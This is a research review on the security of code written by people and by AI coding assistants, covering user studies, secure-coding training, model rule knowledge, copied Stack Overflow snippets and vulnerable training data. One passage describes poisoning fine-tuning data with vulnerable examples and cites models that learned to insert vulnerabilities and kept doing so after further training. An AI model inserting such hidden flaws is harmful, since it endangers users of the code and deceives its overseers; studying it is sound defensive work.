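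The assistant's mistakes often ended up in participants' answers. For the database task, it tended to build the query by joining strings, and 36% of the assisted group submitted code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the group without the assistant. For the folder task, it checked whether a path began with the right name but did not resolve the path first, so an attacker could still reach files outside the folder. Some people without the assistant learned about this problem while searching the web.

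On every task, assisted participants also rated their answers as more secure than the control group rated theirs. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to give insecure answers. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested.

The control group had only 14 people, though, so 7% of it is one person. Simple comparisons of particular mistakes reached statistical significance on several tasks, but when the researchers controlled for experience and corrected for multiple tests, the assistant's effect was not significant on any single task. The regression that pools all five tasks gives p = 0.056. The study is decent evidence of harm from that assistant on the Python and JavaScript tasks, but it provides very little evidence about C.

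In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) studied only C. They randomly assigned students at New York University to write code with or without suggestions from a weaker OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, and 58 submitted code. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list stored as a linked list. Three researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading every submission together, without knowing which group it came from.

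The researchers tested whether assistance raised the rate of severe bugs by more than 10%, a margin they borrowed from medical trials. For functions that compiled, they could rule out an increase that large in severe bugs per line (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result just missed significance (p = 0.06), although the assisted group's average was lower. The study therefore shows that any harm was probably below their chosen threshold on one measure, but not that the assistant was harmless.

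The tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Encryption and database code depend on choosing the right library or method, and if an assistant picks the wrong one, the code is insecure before the user has thought about the choice. The shopping list task mostly requires careful handling of memory. Both groups did this badly, averaging about two severe bugs per function, so there was less room for an assistant to make the code worse. Perry and colleagues' inconclusive result on a C task fits this explanation, though they also used a stronger model and a separate query window, while the New York students got suggestions as they typed.

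Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the bugs in the assisted group's code came from. The students wrote 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the bugs. The model's suggestions, edited or not, made up about a third of the lines and contained 36% of the bugs, so they had about as many bugs per line as the students' own code.

### The same rate and more vulnerabilities

In the New York data, students with the assistant produced more severe bugs in total, which the headline result does not show. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe bugs with the assistant and 2.09 without it, a difference of 6%. But the assisted students completed 204 such functions and the others completed 139, so the totals were 451 and 290 severe bugs, or roughly 16 and 10 per student.

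Suppose a hypothetical team writes 10,000 lines of code a month with one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, or 10 new vulnerabilities a month. If an assistant lets the team write 30,000 lines a month at the same rate, the total rises to 30. Halving the rate would still leave 15, and the rate would have to fall to a third of the original to bring the total back to 10.

The larger total is less alarming if the amount of software stays fixed. A function that an unassisted student never finished has no bugs, but somebody may have to write it later and will probably add some. In that case the assistant only introduces the bugs sooner. If the assistant leads people to build software they otherwise wouldn't have built, the extra vulnerabilities are a real addition. Someone choosing between a model and a programmer for a fixed job should compare vulnerabilities per finished program. A team that has to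 fix or defend everything a company ships needs the total, and vulnerabilities per developer is closer to that.

The percentage of programs with a vulnerability is a poor basis for comparison when the programs differ in size. Asare and colleagues compare the 40% of Copilot programs that were vulnerable with a report by the security company Synopsys, which found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 codebases. These figures don't show that people do twice as badly, because a large codebase is likely to contain at least one vulnerability even if people wrote it carefully. If each function has a 1% chance of being vulnerable, a codebase with 200 independent functions has at least one vulnerability with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

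### Newer assistants

The Codex models in these two trials were retired long ago, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models more often write code that works and is secure. More recent user studies report less discouraging results for assistants, though not for the finished programs.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired developers through the freelancing site Upwork and assigned them to work without AI or with the free or paid version of Google's Gemini. The researchers asked them to build a small web application for user accounts and links, and to pay attention to security. They scored each working program from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five problems avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. None of the differences was statistically significant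 after correction, though the one between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

Most of the improvement was in password storage and SQL injection. Insecure password storage fell from 40% of working programs without AI to about 19% with Gemini, and SQL injection fell from 21% to about 10%. Around 95% of programs in all groups lacked protection against cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Gemini seems to have helped almost only with the well-known rules that models now mostly follow.

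Jost and colleagues removed 30 of 189 participants afterwards, mostly for using the wrong tools or none. The free-Gemini group lost twice as many people as the group without AI, so the remaining groups may no longer be fully comparable. Still, the bias would have to be large for these scores to hide the kind of harm that Perry and colleagues saw.

Professional developers don't necessarily do better. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professionals worked on tasks with security libraries, with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution either way. Few participants mentioned security to Copilot, although they knew the researchers would assess it.

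These studies all tested people using an assistant. None tested an agent that takes a request and returns a finished change, although much code is now written this way. Researchers testing agents would have to decide what the human does, since a developer who reads every line would get very different results from the same agent than one who approves everything.

### Code in real projects

The dataset behind *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) contains 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, that five coding agents made in public repositories. Finding the right human code to compare them with is difficult.

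*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares agents' pull requests with human ones in the same repositories, which keeps the project and its reviewers roughly constant. The comparison can't control for the type of work, because developers choose what to delegate. If they give agents the routine jobs and keep the login system for themselves, the agents' code will look safer than it would if both did the same work. After a reviewer has corrected a change, its remaining flaws also depend as much on the reviewer as on the agent.

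Authorship is also uncertain, because many developers paste in a model's code and commit it under their own names. Improta and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Mao and colleagues addressed this by using rules and a language model to detect AI-written code. Any such detector makes mistakes, and mistakes unrelated to security make the two groups look more alike. If 10% of AI-written changes and 5% of human ones were vulnerable, and a fifth of the changes labeled human came from models, 6% of that group would be vulnerable. The measured difference would then be four percentage points instead of five.

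Scanners can recognize many leaked passwords and access keys by their format, but comparing the share of commits that leak one can mislead, because that share depends on how big the commits are. If AI-assisted commits are typically three times as long, the share will be nearly three times as high even when the rate per line is the same. Counts of hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) can also mislead. In the paired functions, Semgrep found them 784 times in people's Java code and 5,199 times in DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek was given only a comment and a function signature, with no real password to leak, so most of the credentials in its code are presumably placeholders. Writing placeholders into code is a bad habit, but they don't give anyone access until a developer replaces them with a real password.

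Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar counts published CVEs that it can trace to AI-written code, which are more convincing evidence than an analyzer's warnings. The count is probably far too low, because it misses unreported flaws and AI code that carries no trace of its origin. It is also a total rather than a rate. It could rise because models wrote worse code, but also because they wrote more code with the same rate of flaws, more tools signed their commits, or researchers searched harder.

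## Teaching secure-coding rules

People who teach secure coding usually assume that programmers write vulnerable code because they don't know the rules. Some of the best evidence on whether they're right comes from a contest that many teams entered right after taking a security course.

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest with three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first build a program from a specification and earn points for correctness and speed. They then receive one another's source code and earn points for attacks that work. Finally, they repair their own programs. Builders lose four times as many points for a security flaw as for an ordinary bug.

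Votipka and colleagues spent six months examining 94 of the projects. Depending on the year, teams had built a log that outsiders should be unable to read or alter, a bank and cash machine that communicate over a network the attacker controls, or a shared database with rules about who may see what. About three quarters of the projects came from teams finishing an online course sequence that covered software security and cryptography. These students, mostly working professionals, needed to succeed in the contest to get their diploma. The researchers identified 182 distinct vulnerabilities by reading the projects and reviewing 866 exploits from rival teams.

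### Three kinds of error

Votipka and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities by their apparent cause:

| Error type | What the team did | Projects affected | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No implementation | Never attempted a necessary defence | 50% | 72 |
| Misunderstanding | Attempted the defence but got the concept wrong | 56% | 71 |
| Mistake | Had the right idea and slipped while programming it | 21% | 39 |

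The paper's headline figure, that 78% of projects contained an error of understanding, covers both missing defences and misunderstood ones.

Most teams that left out a defence had overlooked something the specification didn't spell out. In 45% of projects, the team missed at least one such "unintuitive" requirement altogether. The most common omission was a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag, computed with a secret key, that reveals tampering. Encryption hides a log's contents, but an attacker may still be able to alter it. 23 teams used encryption but did nothing to detect changes.

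One team did use MACs but misunderstood what needed protecting. It computed a separate tag for each log entry, so nobody could change an entry unnoticed, but an attacker could still delete, duplicate or reorder whole entries. Most misunderstandings were similar, with teams picking a suitable tool and then breaking one of its assumptions, for example by supplying a fixed value where a library needed a random one.

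A typical mistake occurred in one team's defence against replay attacks, in which an attacker records a valid message, such as a deposit, and sends it again. The team gave every message a number to be used only once, called a nonce, and checked incoming numbers against a list. In simplified form:

```python
def check_replay(nonce):
    if nonce in seen_nonces:
        raise ReplayError("message already received")
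    # The team forgot this line: seen_nonces.add(nonce)
```

The list stays empty, so the check never stops anything. The team clearly understood the attack, so another lecture on it would not have helped.

Rival teams exploited all but one of the 39 mistakes, compared with 71% of the misunderstandings. Reviewers and testers therefore have a good chance of catching such mistakes, while a misunderstanding of cryptography is more likely to go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject reads the code.

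### Security training as a predictor

Votipka and colleagues reviewed the course's lecture slides and found that they covered every defence the contest required, but 55% of the course teams still left out at least one of the unintuitive ones. Course teams did not differ significantly from other teams on any of the three error types, nor did more experienced teams differ significantly from less experienced ones.

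The comparison was not randomized, but Parker and colleagues describe the university students who also took part as less experienced and less trained than the course participants, so the course teams should have had an advantage. The groups were small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected, and Votipka and colleagues conclude only that any effect of training was probably small. All the teams knew that rivals would attack their programs, so they were thinking about security, but they still missed particular attacks.

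Acar, Stransky and colleagues gave 307 active GitHub users the same short tasks, including storing credentials and encrypting data (*Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, 2017). Participants who reported a security background did not write significantly more secure code than the others. Years of experience did make a difference in this study, unlike in the contest, perhaps because contest participants already averaged almost nine years. Participants reported their own security background, which could mean anything from a single lecture to a career.

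Code review seems to be similar. In the *Less is More* (2022) experiment, developers looked for vulnerabilities in a code change. The only background variable with a significant effect was whether they said they consider vulnerabilities when they write code, and those who did were better at finding one of the flaws. Such a habit is closer to a security norm than taking courses is.

### What developers say they know

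*Training developers to code securely*, a survey of 962 developers, found that the majority get no training in secure coding, while some get inadequate training and others get excellent training.

Espinha Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, surveyed 194 industrial developers in a project led from Siemens. They asked each developer about three weaknesses common in their main programming language. On average, 71% said they knew the weakness and 71% said they understood its consequences, but only 49% said they could recognize it in code and 50% said they could write code without it. Of the 37 Python developers, for example, 20 said they knew about cross-site scripting but only 12 said they could avoid it.

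These answers suggest a gap of about 20 percentage points between having heard of a weakness and being able to prevent it. The true gap may be wider, because nobody tested the developers, and people tend to overrate themselves.

Only 29% of the C and C++ programmers knew the CERT standard, and only 40% of the Java and Python programmers knew OWASP's. Developers mostly opposed ignoring a guideline to deliver faster but tended to accept ignoring one that seemed unreasonable. More teaching may not change these views.

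The setting of a survey on secure coding matters when interpreting its results. *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (Espinha Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot with 59 developers, conducted during a three-day workshop on secure coding, in which 85.5% recognized the importance of secure-coding guidelines. In the larger survey, developers gave only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 to the statement that following the guidelines was an important part of their company's product development.

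### Trials of training

In a strong trial, researchers would randomly assign developers to training or no training, wait a few months, and then attack programs the developers wrote without being reminded about security. Few such trials exist, and most evaluations measure something easier.

In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) had twelve developers use GPT-5.2 to build part of a Java system for managing user accounts. The developers then took security training and built a different part from the same starting point. The training taught them to consider where a defence belongs, for example in the framework's settings or in the application's own access rules, and to state their security assumptions when prompting the model.

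The number of weaknesses in the submitted code fell from 162 to 111, and critical ones fell from 24 to 5. On a score weighted by severity, nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse (p = 0.006). Authorization weaknesses fell from 30 to 14, but weaknesses in session handling stayed at eight and those involving availability and abuse rose from 13 to 15.

The study had no control group. Everyone took the training between the two rounds, so some of the improvement may come from having just built something similar. Two of the researchers also judged all the submissions. I would not dismiss the result, because practice alone doesn't easily explain why the largest gains were in the areas the training had emphasized. But the participants were learning to instruct a model, and what they learned may not carry over to code they write themselves. Even after training, they left about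 nine weaknesses in each project.

Other evaluations don't measure whether a course makes later code safer. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers showed students weaknesses inserted into textbook examples or the students' own projects, then asked 71 of them how well they felt they understood. *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) retested junior developers on securing code without help, but after they had used an analysis tool rather than taken a course. Its abstract reports that the researchers' own tool produced 17% more learning than other tools, but the introduction reports 9%.

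Training companies have far more data but weaker study designs. In *Trust Score reveals the value of secure by design upskilling initiatives*, the training company Secure Code Warrior credits training with reducing vulnerabilities, based on data from more than 250,000 learners at over 600 organizations. Companies that train their developers thoroughly probably also review code more carefully and buy better tools, so the data can't isolate the effect of training.

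### Weaknesses that courses have covered for decades

If teaching worked well, the most familiar weaknesses should be rare by now, but counts of published vulnerabilities can't show whether they are. Espinha Gasiba and colleagues note in their pilot paper that the yearly number of CVE entries more than doubled, from 6,447 in 2016 to 14,714 in 2017. Programmers are very unlikely to have become twice as careless in a year, so most of the increase must come from changes in how people find and record vulnerabilities.

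Injection fell from first place in OWASP's Top Ten in 2017 to third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. That is consistent with progress, but a ranking also changes when other problems grow, and frameworks that build database queries safely spread over the same period. For cryptography, Votipka and colleagues cite two analyses of Android apps that show no sign of improvement. The first found at least one misuse in 88% of apps using cryptographic libraries, and the later one found misuse in 95%. The two analyses used different checkers, so the higher figure doesn't show that things got worse.

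Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 20 students wrote code to store passwords, half of them with explicit instructions to do it securely. Students who understood the concepts did not always write a secure solution.

### What models know

Models are trained on far more security advice than any student has read. Patir and colleagues first tested how much of this advice the models could use to answer questions, then looked at the code the models wrote.

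A language model turned 456 rules from OWASP and the CERT standards for C and C++ into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what a rule says, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. One question describes a web service that returns another user's profile without checking permissions, and asks whether the cause is unsanitized input or a missing authorization check.

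The four main systems in the study were GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, Qwen2.5-14B and two versions of Qwen2.5-14B with further security training. They scored 94% to 97% on the OWASP rules and 86% to 91% on the CERT rules. On both CERT standards, every system did worst at explaining why a violation is dangerous. The extra security training did not raise the scores.

Scores in the mid-90s are probably about as high as this test allows, because a human check of 100 questions found that the answer key was right for 93. But many questions offer only two answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. The test also makes the security issue obvious, whereas a programmer has to notice it in a request that never mentions it. The results are therefore good evidence that models know the rules, but much weaker evidence that they would think of them unprompted.

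Developers probably know less than the models. According to Dark Reading's *Study* (2013), about 600 developers averaged 59% on a 15-question quiz by the services firm Denim Group, and most had had fewer than three days of security training. The quizzes are too different to compare directly, but ignorance of the rules seems unlikely to explain more of the models' failures than of people's.

### From answers to code

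Patir and colleagues then compared each system's knowledge score with its secure-and-working rate. The rate was on average 48 points lower on CWEval's single functions and 73 points lower on BaxBench's web applications.

Those numbers overstate the knowledge-action gap in security, because they also count programs that simply don't work. The table separates the two kinds of failure for the two models without special prompts or extra training:

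| Model and benchmark | Knowledge score | Secure and working | Working but vulnerable | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, functions | 92.3% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, web applications | 92.3% | 34.2% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, functions | 90.6% | 41.2% | 27.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, web applications | 90.6% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 87.2% |

Qwen's gap on web applications is 87 points, but almost all of its failures are broken programs, so the gap is weak evidence of whether it applies security rules. The conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are vulnerable, is more informative. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini knows nine tenths of the rules, yet 29% of its working functions and 35% of its working web applications had an exploitable flaw.

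The most direct test of a knowledge-action gap is to ask a model about the flaw it has just written. Kharma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Khoury and colleagues that comes close to this test. In that study, ChatGPT often wrote insecure programs but could recognize and explain the vulnerabilities when the researchers asked about them.

### Four outcomes for working code

To find out whether a model had ignored the relevant rule or applied it badly, Patir and colleagues had two language models work out which combinations of rules would be enough to stop each attack. The same two models then judged whether each working program followed one of those combinations, with a third model call to settle disagreements. Combining that verdict with the security test gives four outcomes:

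| Outcome | Follows the rules? | Attack fails? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled success | Yes | Yes | The program passes a username and password to the database separately from the query |
| Secure by other means | No | Yes | The program confirms that a file path stays inside the right folder, a defence missing from the listed combinations |
| Compliant but vulnerable | Yes | No | The program validates a web header for the wrong property |
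| Actuation failure | No | No | The program puts a user's text into a web page without escaping it |

The header example involves HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), which depends on a line break in the header value. The model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned for security, accepted only certain header names and then validated the value. In outline, its code did this:

```python
if name not in ALLOWED_HEADERS:
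    raise ValueError("header not allowed")
value.encode("utf-8")   # raises an error if the text can't be encoded
response.headers[name] = value
```

Line breaks are valid in UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, so the attacker's value passes the check unchanged. The model had followed the rule "validate input", which doesn't specify what to look for, and missed the one-line fix of rejecting line breaks.

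In 1,100 cases a program was secure without following the rules, while in only 287 it followed the rules but was still vulnerable. Written rules evidently leave out many defences that work. The exact counts are uncertain because the automatic checks of whether a program followed the rules were right only about 82% of the time when a person reviewed a sample.

### Comparing the models' errors with people's

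The header check closely resembles the log with a separate MAC for each entry, because both programs contain a recognizable defence that protects the wrong thing. "Compliant but vulnerable" therefore roughly corresponds to "misunderstanding" among human errors. An actuation failure, in which the program contains no relevant defence, corresponds to "no implementation".

The models' outcomes have no separate category for simple mistakes. If a program omits `seen_nonces.add(nonce)` by mistake, judges could classify it as compliant but vulnerable or as an actuation failure, depending on how generously they read it. The outcomes describe what the code contains, while Votipka and colleagues tried to infer why the team wrote it.

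The circumstances also differ, because contest teams left out defences even though they expected attacks and lost points for every flaw, while the models in the basic tests got a request that didn't mention security. A reminder may therefore be enough to correct a model's omission, but the contest teams had already had one. A person who thinks encryption prevents tampering will probably make the same error in the next project, but a model may write the defence on one attempt and omit it on another. Patir and colleagues took only one sample per task, so they can't tell whether an omission reflects a stable misconception or chance.

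### Whether more knowledge would help

Knowledge predicts results to some extent. Across ten models, Patir and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the models' knowledge scores and the share of their code that was both secure and working on CWEval (p = 0.025). A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. For web applications, the correlation was 0.63, just short of significance (p = 0.056).

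Most of this correlation comes from the three weakest models. CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and one of the fine-tuned Qwen models have the three lowest knowledge scores and the three lowest secure-and-working rates on CWEval. Among the other seven models, which all score between 90% and 92.3% on knowledge, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.15. Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the lowest knowledge score of the seven, writes secure, working functions 55.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which has the second-highest knowledge score.

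Seven models within about two points of each other can't show that knowledge stops mattering. The full correlation also wouldn't show that teaching a model more rules makes its code safer, because more capable models tend to do better at both quizzes and programming. Interventions are better evidence. Naming the relevant rule in the prompt barely changed how often the code was both secure and working. Letting GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini work as an agent raised that rate considerably without teaching it any new rules.

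Both research groups recommend a different kind of teaching. Votipka and colleagues suggest having developers practise implementing defences and get feedback on their errors, as they do in the contest. Patir and colleagues propose training models on examples that connect an attacker's input to the sink, the rule that applies there, and the smallest change that stops the attack without breaking the program. For the header task, such an example would show the line break reaching the response and the single line of code that rejects it.

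## The code that programmers and models learn from

Programmers and models both learn largely by copying existing code, so better examples might help more than better rules. Researchers have tested this directly with people.

### Four places to look things up

In *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 Android developers, mostly students, four small programming tasks. One group could use only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and a fourth anything. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task had both safe and unsafe solutions. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose certificate, which proves a server's identity, named a different address. Accepting any certificate removes the resulting error but also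 lets an attacker pose as the server. The researchers had checked that every resource contained a secure answer to every task.

| Resource | Working solutions | Secure and working | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 49% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 27% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 34% |

Working code from the Stack Overflow group was more than three times as likely to be vulnerable as working code from the documentation group. But the two groups produced the same number of secure, working solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 working but insecure solutions, while the documentation group more often failed to produce working code. Which group did better depends on what happens to unfinished tasks. On a real job, somebody has to finish them, probably after searching further.

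Developers with only the documentation or the books could often explain the safe approach but couldn't turn it into working code. Those using Stack Overflow usually found code that ran, and one pasted it in after remarking "I know this is a very bad idea". Of the 20 relevant threads with working code, ten had only insecure code, and only three of those ten included any discussion of the risk. Developers with a free choice tended to read the documentation first and paste from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Developers given the books still did well on both security and functionality, but only one person with a free choice opened a book.

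### One snippet in 180,000 apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, looked for the same habit in finished software. They collected about 4,000 Android snippets from Stack Overflow that use security libraries, labelled 1,360 by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest. It rated 30% insecure. They then searched 1.3 million free Android apps for copies and found at least one of the snippets in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9% contained an insecure snippet.

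The second figure comes mostly from a single snippet, which switches off certificate checks and appears in 180,388 of the 196,403 affected apps. It therefore doesn't mean that almost everything people copy is dangerous. All the other insecure snippets together appear in 43,941 apps, about 3% of all the apps studied.

It's also unclear how much of this code came from Stack Overflow, so the study is better evidence of how far a bad example can spread than of where it starts. Insecure connection code in 182,659 apps matched a snippet in a question, while code in only 22,040 matched one in an answer. People often post their own faulty code when they ask for help, so some apps may have got the snippet from the same source as the person asking.

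Votes on the site were of little help in identifying insecure answers, which scored almost as well as secure ones (4.4 points against 4.8). The insecure answers also had nearly twice as many views.

### Better code to copy

Programmers who paste code could paste it from a source of safe code. Geierhaas, Ortloff and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Hash*, built a website with ready-made code for storing passwords, enforcing a password policy and generating one-time login codes. They asked 179 freelance developers to program all three. One group used the site, another used a version with a wizard that assembles the code, and a third used its usual resources. The table shows how often the developers' code was both secure and working.

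| Task | Snippets | Snippets with wizard | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password storage | 93% | 82% | 33% |
| Password policy | 91% | 75% | 36% |
| One-time codes | 86% | 79% | 16% |

These are among the largest effects of any intervention on programmers, and the code was no less likely to work. On password storage, for example, the code worked 97% of the time with the snippets and 81% without them. The wizard had no measurable additional effect.

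Within the two groups that had the site, developers who copied its code failed on 8 of 281 tasks, while those who wrote their own failed on 45 of 64. The developers who ignored the snippets may have been less careful in general, so copying may not explain all of the difference. Two developers who pasted the password code still made it insecure by replacing its random salt with a fixed value. A salt is extra data that the program mixes into each password before scrambling it, and it has to differ between users so that an attacker can't crack many passwords at once.

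The test favoured the site, because the site covered exactly the three tasks and the researchers gave participants the link. A developer who doesn't realize that a task involves security has no reason to visit such a site. In the Android experiment, only four participants typed "secure" or "security" into a search box.

### Why a model writes the commonest version

In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a piece of code and pays a penalty that grows as the probability of the real continuation shrinks. Suppose that 90% of public programs write a log message unchanged and 10% remove the line breaks first. If the model gives the unsafe version probability p, its average penalty is

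−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 0.9. The model does best by matching the frequencies in its data, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the code is safe.

Models can then exaggerate the majority when they generate text. Coding tools often use a "temperature" below 1, which favours likely continuations. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one programmer in ten follows a safe habit and the model has learned that proportion, T = 0.5 raises the unsafe version's share from 90% to 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 99%, so the safe habit almost disappears from the model's output. Later training changes these probabilities, so the calculation describes only where a model starts.

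Models also copy from the prompt. One CWEval task is to unpack an archive into a folder. An archive can contain a file named `../../settings`, where each `..` means "one folder up", so a careless program writes it outside the intended folder (path traversal, CWE-22). The defence is a short check, which in Python could be:

```python
target = (folder / entry_name).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(folder.resolve()):
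    raise ValueError("file would land outside the folder")
```

For C and C++, the prompt included an extraction example without a check for path traversal, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the models copied the example along with its flaw. The Python programs called a library function that unpacks everything, without turning on its filter. In Go, the models had neither an example nor such a function, so they mostly wrote their own check, and path traversal was clearly less common. The models did better with no example than with a bad one, and cleaning the training data would not remove a bad example from the prompt.

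### How much training code is vulnerable

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) scanned 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models. The scanner, Semgrep, flagged 5% of them, but most of the findings concerned matters such as style or maintainability. A fifth of the flagged functions, about 1% of the total, had a security problem. In *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025), the scanner Bandit flagged 6% of 113,811 Python functions from another public collection.

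*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) matched the files in The Stack's second version against a record of nearly all public code changes, instead of scanning the code itself. In the smallest, most heavily filtered edition, 19,944 of 87 million files (about 0.02%) had a later version whose change note mentioned a numbered vulnerability (CVE). These notes named 6,947 different CVEs. The share of files is small, but the method counts only flaws that someone found, numbered and mentioned when fixing them.

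These small shares are consistent with models getting log injection wrong almost every time, because most functions never write outside input to a log. If one function in 100 does, and nine out of ten of those are unsafe, then less than 1% of the collection has the flaw, but 90% of the relevant examples do. The share among relevant examples determines what a model learns about log messages, and scans of whole collections don't measure it.

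### Removing and repairing bad examples

Improta and colleagues then tested whether cleaner examples produce cleaner code. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small open-weight model, on the full set of functions, and another on the same set without the roughly 6% that Semgrep had flagged or couldn't parse. Both copies then wrote code for the same 551,641 functions. The counts of security findings below are estimates from the published totals and percentages.

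| | Before fine-tuning | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with any finding | 7.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Security findings | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.5% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Working rate on a separate test | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the training examples barely reduced how often the model wrote working code, and the one-point difference on 164 test problems was not statistically significant. Security findings fell by about 45%, less than the 63% fall in the number of functions with any finding. One likely reason so many findings remained is that the model had already been pre-trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Improta and colleagues could clean only the examples used after that.

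The researchers used Semgrep both to choose the training examples and to grade the results, so the second model may have learned to avoid only the flaws that Semgrep detects. Any flaw that Semgrep misses stayed in the training data and was not counted in the output. The researchers ran no attacks. Similarly, cleaning a collection with Bandit 1.7.5 would not remove code that lets attackers forge log entries, because that version has no check for log injection.

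Xia and Alalfi also trained one model on filtered code and one on unfiltered code, but their experiment provides little evidence because they tried only five prompts and most of the resulting programs were too broken to judge. In the one useful comparison, the model trained on filtered code kept the username separate from the database query, as it should, but then repeated the same condition over and over.

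Deleting a flawed function also removes anything useful that could be learned from it. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing old files with their repaired versions, which would correct the flaw and keep the rest of the code. They didn't train a model on the repaired files, so the benefit is unknown. Their method finds repairs by searching change notes for words such as "fix", and in a sample of 20 such changes, three were not clearly bug fixes. Another option is to keep the flawed code but label it as insecure, so that the model doesn't learn it as the normal way to write code. Developers could also have a model write new, safe examples, but they would need to test these with attacks, since models often make the same mistakes that the examples are meant to correct.

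### Examples planted on purpose

A model can also learn flaws that someone deliberately planted in its training data. Improta and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of fewer than 700 functions and varied the share that was vulnerable. The more vulnerable examples a set contained, the more vulnerabilities the model wrote. This supports the idea that bad examples cause bad code, but the sets were too small to show how many planted examples would influence a model trained on billions of files. The behavior may be hard to remove afterwards. Jahanshahi and Mockus cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which models that had learned to insert vulnerabilities largely kept doing so after further fine-tuning.

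### Whether cleaner data would be enough

A model can produce some flaws more often than they appear in its training data. In Improta and colleagues' experiment, the full training set contained few pointless conditions, where both branches do the same thing, and few method calls with missing parentheses, but the model trained on it produced many of both. Syntax errors were eight times as common in its output as in its training data. These aren't security flaws, but a missing security check could arise in the same way.

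Many other flaws depend on context that a single function doesn't show, such as whether outsiders can influence the messages that reach `log_message`. When labelling snippets, Fischer and colleagues listed AES in CBC mode, a common encryption setting, as both secure and insecure, because the known attack works only when a client and a server exchange messages. A filter that checks only the snippet has to keep both the secure and insecure uses or delete both. Missing permission checks are even harder to detect, since the function that returns a user's profile may rely on a check in another file.

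A model trained without any vulnerable code would probably be worse at recognizing it. People use models to review code as well as write it, and a reviewer has to recognize, for example, code that lets an attacker forge log entries. Some fine-tuning methods also depend on training a model on both secure and insecure versions of the same function. It therefore makes sense to reduce the share of unsafe code in the training data or mark it clearly, but removing all of it could do harm.

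### Why different models make the same mistake

Companies train their models separately, yet almost all of the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested fail on log injection and HTTP response splitting. The most likely explanation is shared training data. Each company collects much the same public code, and with so many examples, chance differences between collections average out. Separately trained models therefore learn nearly the same way to write a log line. Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which would pass on the same coding patterns.

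A programmer learns from far fewer examples than a model does. Suppose again that 90% of public examples are unsafe, and that three programmers each imitate one at random. The chance that at least one of them writes the safe version is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. For three models that have learned the 90% figure and generate code at temperature 0.5, the chance is less than 4%.

Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and other causes could contribute. For example, training that rewards models only for passing functional tests would leave the same flaws in place. Model families also differ widely on cross-site scripting, so what a company does after collecting the data matters.

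Programmers also make the same mistakes as one another. The certificate snippet spread among them, and nearly all the freelancers' web applications in Jost and colleagues' study lacked the same protection against forged requests. But a third of the people who used their usual resources for the password task in Geierhaas and colleagues' study got it right, so a team that compared several people's solutions would have had a good chance of finding a safe one. If three different models were asked for a log function, they would probably all produce the same flaw.

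## Fine-tuning models to write secure code

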